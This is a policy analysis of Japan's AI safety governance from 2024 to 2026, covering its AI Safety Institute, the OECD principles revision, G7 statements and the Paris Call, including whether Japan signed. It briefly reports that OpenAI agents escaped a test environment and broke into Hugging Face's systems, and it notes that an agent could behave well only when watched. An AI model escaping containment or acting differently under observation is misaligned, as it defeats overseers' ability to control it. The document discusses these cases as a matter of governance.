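Japan's government founded the AI Safety Institute in February 2024, after Britain's AI Safety Summit, and placed it inside a public agency for information technology. That year's innovation strategy made it the country's central institution for AI safety (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). The OECD describes the institute as a national hub for the technical assessment of advanced AI.

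The institute has published guides to evaluating AI safety and red-teaming. It also leads work on joint testing in an international network of similar bodies, according to an undated briefing from Japan's Cabinet Office. Joint tests can help countries find out whether a model that behaves safely in English also does so in Japanese. Neither these tests nor the AI Promotion Act, which does not mention the institute, gives it the power to examine a model without the developer's consent.

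The briefing lists 31 staff at Japan's institute, some of whom also hold posts elsewhere, and ¥380 million from the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. Britain's institute had about 200 staff in September 2025 and an initial budget of £100 million (roughly ¥20 billion), more than 50 times as much. The Japanese figure covers only one supplementary budget, however, and may understate the institute's total funding. The Cabinet Office called Japan's budget and staff overwhelmingly smaller than those in Britain and the United States.

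In December 2025 the Japanese government promised to double the staff of its AI safety institute immediately, with Britain's institute as the benchmark. Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported that the Japanese institute had roughly 30 people, so doubling would still leave it with less than a third of the British number. The July 2026 plan calls for more technical experts but gives no new target.

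Even so, the institute is counter-evidence. The cabinet promised to double the institute's staff in the same document that set the aim of becoming the most AI-friendly country, so it did not see the two as alternatives. The July plan also gave the institute more work on frontier models. Sixty people could usefully check what new models can do in cybersecurity, but they would probably struggle to also run biological trials, write guides for ordinary businesses and represent Japan in talks on standards.

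### The 2024 revision of the OECD principles

In May 2024 Japan chaired the OECD ministerial meeting at which the member countries revised their AI Recommendation. The revision added the clause on overriding, repairing or safely decommissioning systems that risk "undue harm" or show "undesired behaviour".

The new clause clearly improved on the 2019 text for human control, since the earlier text mentioned human determination only as an example of a safeguard. It covers the whole system, so it goes beyond letting a person review one of its decisions. If an agent running a warehouse's orders began deleting its own records, the clause would call for a way to stop the agent, even if nobody had yet suffered a loss. The clause also covers something the Hiroshima code leaves out.

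But the clause applies only "as appropriate", and it doesn't specify who should be able to stop a system or how quickly. It also works only if someone notices the undesired behaviour. An agent that behaved well whenever it was watched could comply with the wording and still be dangerous.

Japan deserves some credit for this, but probably not much more than any other chair would, since OECD committees draft such texts well before the ministers meet. Japan's role as chair shows that it was willing to see the clause adopted, which fits its own 2016 proposal, but does not show that Japan asked for the clause.

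The OECD adopted the revision a year before Japan passed the AI Promotion Act, and the AI Safety Institute was set up even earlier. Japan's ruling party was considering binding rules at the time. The revision and the institute are good evidence that Japan took severe risk seriously in early 2024, but they show little about what it did after promotion became its main policy.

### Whether promotion at home changed the international texts

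The G7 leaders' statement of June 2025, "AI for Prosperity", is the best comparison because it shows what the members wanted to discuss when Japan was not chairing the group. At the summit in Kananaskis, Canada, the leaders launched a roadmap for getting businesses to adopt AI. According to CAIDP's record, they planned to "leverage the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process" to "foster trust". The process had begun as a response to the opportunities and risks of generative AI, but the leaders now planned to use it to make businesses comfortable with using AI.

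This reasoning is close to that of Japan's first Basic Plan, in which managing risk also helps people feel able to try AI. But the G7 statement came six months before the plan and only 13 days after the AI Promotion Act became law, so other governments had no time to see how the Act worked and copy it. They could have known about the bill, but the Canadian government wanted its small firms to use AI and had little need for Japan to suggest it.

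The United States changed direction even earlier, and its change mattered more. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the new administration revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025 and ordered a plan to remove barriers to AI development. In February the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The plan followed in July and contains more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government use of AI and international policy. A G7 text on frontier risk would have needed American support, and the United States, not Japan, was withholding support.

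The return of a less regulatory government in Washington probably made it easier for Japan to act at home on the preference for soft law it had held since 2016. Japan's ruling party was considering binding duties in February 2024, Washington changed course in January 2025, and the Act followed that spring without such duties. This timing suggests that Japan might have followed the Americans in domestic policy too, but labour shortages and low use of AI would have been good reasons to promote AI under any American president.

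The G7 did not rewrite the Hiroshima code after Japan's law passed. The closest thing to a revision was version 2.0 of the reporting framework, which invited smaller firms to take part but also included more questions about systemic risk. In December 2025 the G7 ministers, under Canada's presidency, issued an AI adoption toolkit for small and medium-sized businesses and asked the OECD to make the Hiroshima reports easier to understand. Interest in small firms was therefore widespread in the G7 and cannot be attributed to Japan alone.

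Japan founded and hosts the Friends Group, and announced the group's 2026 meeting as one about using AI. Two of the five initiatives in the group's action plan concern deployment and skills. Japan's domestic priorities very probably helped to shape this agenda, but it is less certain that they changed it. The group's first in-person meeting, in February 2025, produced no similar plan to compare with the second meeting's. The G7 had also already linked the Hiroshima process to closing digital divides in March 2024, under Italy's presidency and more than a year before the Act.

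Japan thus bears some responsibility for how little the Friends Group does about severe risk, but much less for the G7's shift towards promoting AI adoption. This judgement would change if evidence showed that Japanese negotiators had opposed language on frontier risk at Kananaskis, or that the Japanese ministry had rejected an earlier version of the action plan with stronger projects on weapons or loss of control.

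### The limits of Japan's strategy

Wang and Yokoyama's review in *Risk Sciences* finds that promotion has partly achieved its aim of wider AI use. Since the Act passed, personal use of generative AI has risen sharply, and Japanese firms are trying it out at about the same rate as firms elsewhere. The timing alone does not show that the Act caused the increase, because AI models also improved a great deal in those months. Small companies still lag behind large ones in using AI regularly. Guidelines and encouragement make it easier to try AI, but they do not provide the money, engineers or authority that a small manufacturer would need to rebuild its processes around it.

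Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance gives weak protection against rare events with very large effects. The pressures that ordinarily make a Japanese company follow official advice depend on experience of earlier failures. If a bank's AI model treats loan applicants unfairly, customers complain, newspapers report it and officials can tell other banks to check their own models. An AI-assisted epidemic might give nobody a chance to learn from the first case. A company that had never seen such an event would also find it easy to put off expensive tests.

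They also worry that writing AI promotion into law could make it harder to introduce firm rules later, even if they were needed. Officials whose job is to increase the use of AI may be slow to propose limits on it, and companies may take the absence of duties as a promise that none will be imposed. But the government can revise the Basic Plan every year without reopening the Act, and this arrangement survived a change of prime minister. The July 2026 revision, for example, produced detailed measures against cyberattacks in seven months. A duty on developers to test their models or withhold dangerous ones would still need a new law.

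## Japan's position when governments returned to frontier risk in 2026

The G7 took up the dangers of frontier AI again in 2026, which tested whether the Hiroshima process was suited to that work. Ministers built on the process in May and October, mainly by citing its reporting framework. But the firmest international commitments Japan joined that year are in the Paris Call of 9 November, which France organized outside the G7. Japan signed it, although one news report said otherwise.

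### The G7 in May and June

France chaired the G7 in 2026, and its digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May. Their declaration (G7, 2026) covers safe AI, AI adoption, the resilience of digital industries and children's online safety. Only a few sentences concern severe risk. According to the Japanese translation, ministers recognised that design flaws and security weaknesses in AI systems can create risks, and that malicious people might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities.

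This list is shorter than the one in the Hiroshima code. Nuclear weapons, self-replication and chain reactions are missing, and the ministers did not mention loss of control. They wanted to address the risks in a way that promotes innovation, and they asked nothing specific of the companies that build frontier models.

They were warmer about the Hiroshima process. They praised its revised reporting framework as a way to make approaches to assessing, reporting and reducing AI risks more consistent, and welcomed the Friends Group's action plan. France would also start discussions with members of the OECD and of an international network of AI testing bodies to make risk assessments easier to compare. That could matter for severe risks. If one institute finds that a model helps novices grow a virus and another finds that it doesn't, governments need to know whether both ran the same test.

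The G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and approached frontier AI largely through finance. According to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026), they called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information about the risks of frontier models. They also asked finance ministers and central bank governors to examine how AI might affect the financial sector. This is a sensible response to a model that can find weaknesses in a bank's software, but central banks are the wrong bodies to assess whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

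The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let other countries use advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The United States had just imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. Japan had a practical interest in the scheme because it makes no frontier models of its own, and its cabinet was about to adopt a plan to use them to search government systems for weaknesses. The Japanese prime minister's official page lists the leaders' working lunch under a title about ensuring the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI.

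### The chair's statement of 20 October

On 23 September, Clément Delangue, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told a UN Security Council meeting about an attack on the company's systems. OpenAI's agents had escaped their testing environment and broken in, according to Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. As far as Delangue's account shows, nobody had told the agents to attack a particular company, so the case was closer to loss of control than to misuse.

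The G7 digital ministers met again on 20 October, by video, and France issued a chair's statement on the security of frontier models. The fullest account comes from 春夏冬 (2026), in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明*, who worked from the Japanese ministry's provisional translation. The statement divides the risks into two groups:

- **Risks from the models themselves:** cybersecurity problems, and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control.
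- **Misuse by malicious people:** cyberattacks, and the development of chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

Loss of control is the important addition, since neither the Hiroshima code nor the May declaration names it. The ministers also discussed what developers could do about these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on sale, but they did not ask companies to adopt any of these measures.

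The ministers wanted a more coordinated approach to understanding risks and sharing information about incidents. One option was a dedicated high-level group. The G7 already has four channels that might deal with a frontier AI emergency: a digital working group, a cybersecurity working group, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and a group of foreign ministry officials. If escaped agents broke into a bank and then a power company, all four might start work separately. The new group would bring them together during a serious, fast-moving incident. The ministers did not decide to create the group, but it remained an option.

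The statement presents the Hiroshima process and the May declaration as the basis for this work. It lists the Hiroshima reporting framework as one of several existing efforts that the G7 could use. Others include the international testing network, standards organisations and an OECD working party.

A regulator can learn from a Hiroshima report how a company says it tests agents or who may halt a release. But companies report only once a year, so Hugging Face could not have learned through the framework that agents were loose. Sharing news of incidents would require a new system or a very different use of the Hiroshima process.

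A chair's statement usually needs less agreement than a joint declaration, and France seems to have used that freedom. 春夏冬 attributes the recognition that frontier AI's risks and opportunities are inherently global to the French presidency rather than to the members as a whole. Nearly the same sentence appears in the Paris Call three weeks later, so France was probably reusing its own wording.

The United States took part in the October meeting, but four weeks earlier President Trump had told the UN General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. His position may explain why the October text refers so often to voluntary cooperation and existing work.

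### What Japan offered

Japan's internal affairs minister, Fujii Hisayuki, attended the October meeting. He called it very important for the G7 to discuss frontier models in more depth, and described the Hiroshima process as a common foundation for AI governance that must be able to respond quickly to new risks. According to 春夏冬, he offered three contributions:

1. Japan would cooperate on safety with the other G7 countries and the OECD, for instance by assessing risks and sharing information.
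2. It would use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values around the world.
3. It would build "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI ecosystems together with like-minded countries and developing countries.

Only the first offer would directly help anyone find out whether a model was dangerous. Japan's AI Safety Institute already did this kind of work, so even that offer was mostly a promise to continue it. The second could spread knowledge of severe risks if the Friends Group addressed them, but its action plan that March hardly did. The third is close to Japan's policy of promoting AI abroad.

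In the contributions that his ministry chose to publish, Fujii did not propose adding loss of control to the Hiroshima code, although the ministers had just discussed it and G7 leaders had promised in 2023 to update the code as the technology changed. He also did not suggest requiring developers that report under the framework to describe escapes like the one at Hugging Face. He may have raised these ideas in parts of the discussion that the ministry did not publish.

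### What the Paris Call contains

President Macron's meeting on 9 November brought governments, companies and researchers together. The declaration they signed, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), covers both misuse (including cyberattacks and CBRN weapons) and loss of control. The main commitments are:

- **Evaluation:** governments, researchers and developers will create a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format.
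- **Safety standards:** the signatories will ensure compliance with rigorous standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with credible independent evaluation.
- **Shutdown:** developers will have mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.
- **Warnings:** all three groups will work on sharing information and on early-warning systems. Governments will also give whistleblowers secure ways to raise concerns.

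The shutdown promise would be relevant to the Hugging Face case because OpenAI, which signed the declaration, has now promised to be able to stop agents like the ones in that case, even during testing. The signatories also recognised the value of reporting "AI control incidents" and earlier warning signs. The Hiroshima code covers information sharing too, but it has no equivalent to the shutdown promise.

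The Paris Call also has gaps. It contains no capability thresholds or penalties, and it commits developers to having an off switch but not to using it. The words "within their control" exclude models that other people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Developers acknowledged that people can strip the safeguards from such models, but did not say what they would do about it. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

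*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, the French safety centre that had published a favourable article on the new Hiroshima questionnaire, thought the Paris Call lacked means of enforcement. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to the Hiroshima code, whose provisions are less demanding.

| Text, 2026 | Severe risks named | Main addition | Use of the Hiroshima process |
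|---|---|---|---|
| G7 ministers' declaration, 29 May | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and radiological misuse | Talks on making risk assessments comparable | Praises the reporting framework |
| Chair's statement, 20 October | The same, and loss of control | Option of a high-level group | A basis for the work; the framework is one existing resource |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Cyber and CBRN misuse; loss of control | Shutdown mechanisms, independent evaluation and early warnings | One of five earlier efforts that laid the groundwork |

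The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), in the version published by the Élysée as host, credits the Hiroshima process only briefly. It names the process first in a list with the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting on AI, the Security Council meeting and the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Leaders from more than twenty countries had issued that last appeal on 21 September to strengthen human supervision of the most advanced systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The list is roughly in order of date, so Hiroshima's first place does not mean that the drafters relied on it most. The shutdown promise is closer to the Seoul commitments than to the Hiroshima process.

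### Whether Japan signed

Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported on 11 November that Prime Minister Takaichi had called for more AI safety at the meeting but had not signed the final document. But the Dutch government's copy, published the day before, lists Japan among the nine countries whose leaders signed, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

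An earlier list probably caused the confusion. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, names only six countries. It omits Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone, but includes a note that the declaration was still open to new endorsements. Anyone relying on that list would naturally conclude that Takaichi had refused to sign.

Neither government explains why Japan was missing at first. Takaichi joined the meeting online, so the delay may have been only administrative. Her officials may also have wanted more time to study the text, which was still changing. The Dutch and French copies, unlike the Canadian one, include "verification" among the areas needing urgent results, so Japan's name appears on the slightly firmer version. It is also unclear why Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, is on the Canadian list of companies but not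 the Dutch one.

Japan was one of four G7 countries on the Dutch list. The United States, Germany and Italy were absent, as were Google, Amazon, Meta and xAI. Japan could have stayed off the list, as its closest ally the United States did, if it had wanted to avoid new promises on frontier risk.

### Takaichi's statements

Takaichi, who had presented the Takamatsu proposal as a minister, recalled it in her message to the Friends Group in March 2026. She told the delegates that in 2016 she had great hopes for AI and expected it to transform the world's economies, so Japan called for an international discussion and put together principles for AI development.

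She presented 2016 and the Hiroshima process as a continuous effort in which Japan led the debate. But she did not mention that one of the principles was human control, or that the G7 had not adopted them. The only risk she named in the message was information security, and she had used almost the same words in her video for India's AI summit a month earlier.

Takaichi named more specific risks as the year went on. On 10 July, she warned a meeting of the government's AI headquarters that people might misuse high-performance AI for cyberattacks, according to her office's record. Jiji Press' *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reported that she added loss of control at the Paris meeting in November. She argued that such dangers cross borders and make international cooperation essential, and that governments should discuss how to support innovation while dealing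 with risks.

This was a notable change, since the Basic Plan her cabinet adopted in July did not name loss of control. Still, she spoke of it 20 days after it appeared in the G7 chair's statement, at a meeting on AI security hosted by France. In 2026, unlike in 2016, she took up the subject after others had put it on the agenda.

### The planned summit

Japan also wants to host an AI summit. Macron supported the idea when he met Takaichi on 1 April 2026, according to a summary by Japan's foreign ministry, 外務省 (2026). In July she told her minister Onoda to start arranging it quickly with other countries so that Japan could host it soon. She repeated the aim when she joined the French-hosted meeting online in November. None of these announcements gives a date, venue or agenda.

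Her reasons for wanting the summit have varied. In July, after a long passage on investment in robots and specialised AI, she introduced it as a way for Japan to pursue its "AI transformation" with the rest of the world. In a November speech about security, she said she hoped it would advance cooperation under a "free and open Indo-Pacific", Japan's main idea for regional diplomacy. A summit planned for the first reason would probably resemble the Friends Group's March meeting, with many projects on skills and adoption. One planned for the second would leave more room to discuss cyberattacks and loss of control.

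The summit could give Japan more influence over frontier risk than it had in the G7 in 2026. As host, Japan would set the agenda, whereas the G7 presidency passes to the United States in 2027. Britain, however, wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). A government that wanted Chinese developers to accept the same tests as American ones might reasonably prefer the G20 to the Hiroshima process, because China is a member.

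The Friends Group will meet in Tokyo on 17 and 18 February 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催* (2026). Japan could use the meeting to add severe risks to the group's work without waiting for the summit.

### A base for others or a voluntary default

春夏冬 argues on practical grounds that the Hiroshima process served as a base. If the G7 had created a new international body for frontier AI, its members would have had to argue over its design and leadership. Because they used existing work instead, Japan could bring a framework that was already operating. This gives Japan more credit for the framework than it deserves, since the OECD runs the questionnaire. But the argument about saved effort is sound, because governments that already have companies' answers in a common format can spend their time on what those answers leave out.

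France's conduct also supports this reading. In their joint statement of April, Macron and Takaichi agreed to promote international governance in line with the Hiroshima process and set up a high-level dialogue on AI. The dialogue first met in Paris on 19 June (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 5 November, four days before the Paris Call, Japanese and French officials discussed AI security again in Tokyo. At the previous round of these talks, in December 2024, the same agenda item was called simply "AI". The two sides described their own work and announced no new agreement, so these meetings show cooperation but not that Japan shaped the French text.

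The other reading is that Japan treats the process as a voluntary default. Whenever frontier risk comes up, its ministers can point to a respected framework they already support and avoid promising anything new. The October meeting fits this reading well. After ministers from seven countries and the EU discussed loss of control, Japan's published response was mostly work it was already doing.

Events in Tokyo two days later were also consistent with this. On 22 October the chief cabinet secretary, Kihara, opened a new government council on AI and digital reform. According to the government's account of the meeting, he set three priorities for the end of the year: describing a society transformed by AI, setting principles for reforming rules to suit it, and speeding up adoption. The government left "strengthening AI governance", among other subjects, until after New Year. It did not drop the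 subject, since Kihara also told ministers to keep reviewing the AI Promotion Act and strengthening the AI Safety Institute.

Japan's signature on the Paris Call is the best evidence against the stronger form of this argument, that Japan supports Hiroshima in order to avoid firmer promises. Japan accepted language on loss of control, independent evaluation and oversight by national authorities that goes beyond the Hiroshima code, while the United States did not. Japan's caution inside the G7 also has a simpler explanation. The United States was willing to discuss voluntary cooperation there, and Japan depends on American companies for frontier models. Japan might have lost goodwill and gained nothing by pressing for duties that the United States would reject.

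It is less clear what Japan will have to do as a signatory. Under the AI Promotion Act, the government cannot order a developer to test a model or follow a safety standard. The Paris Call refers to standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so Japan might recognise its existing voluntary guides and change nothing else. It could also take the commitment to oversight literally, which would probably require a new law.

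In July, Takaichi promised to review the Act so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, which gave some reason to expect the second course. If the review gives the AI Safety Institute a right to examine frontier models before release, Japan's domestic rules will go further than the Hiroshima code. There will be a much stronger case that the Hiroshima process has become Japan's substitute for firmer rules if the review ends with another request for voluntary reports.
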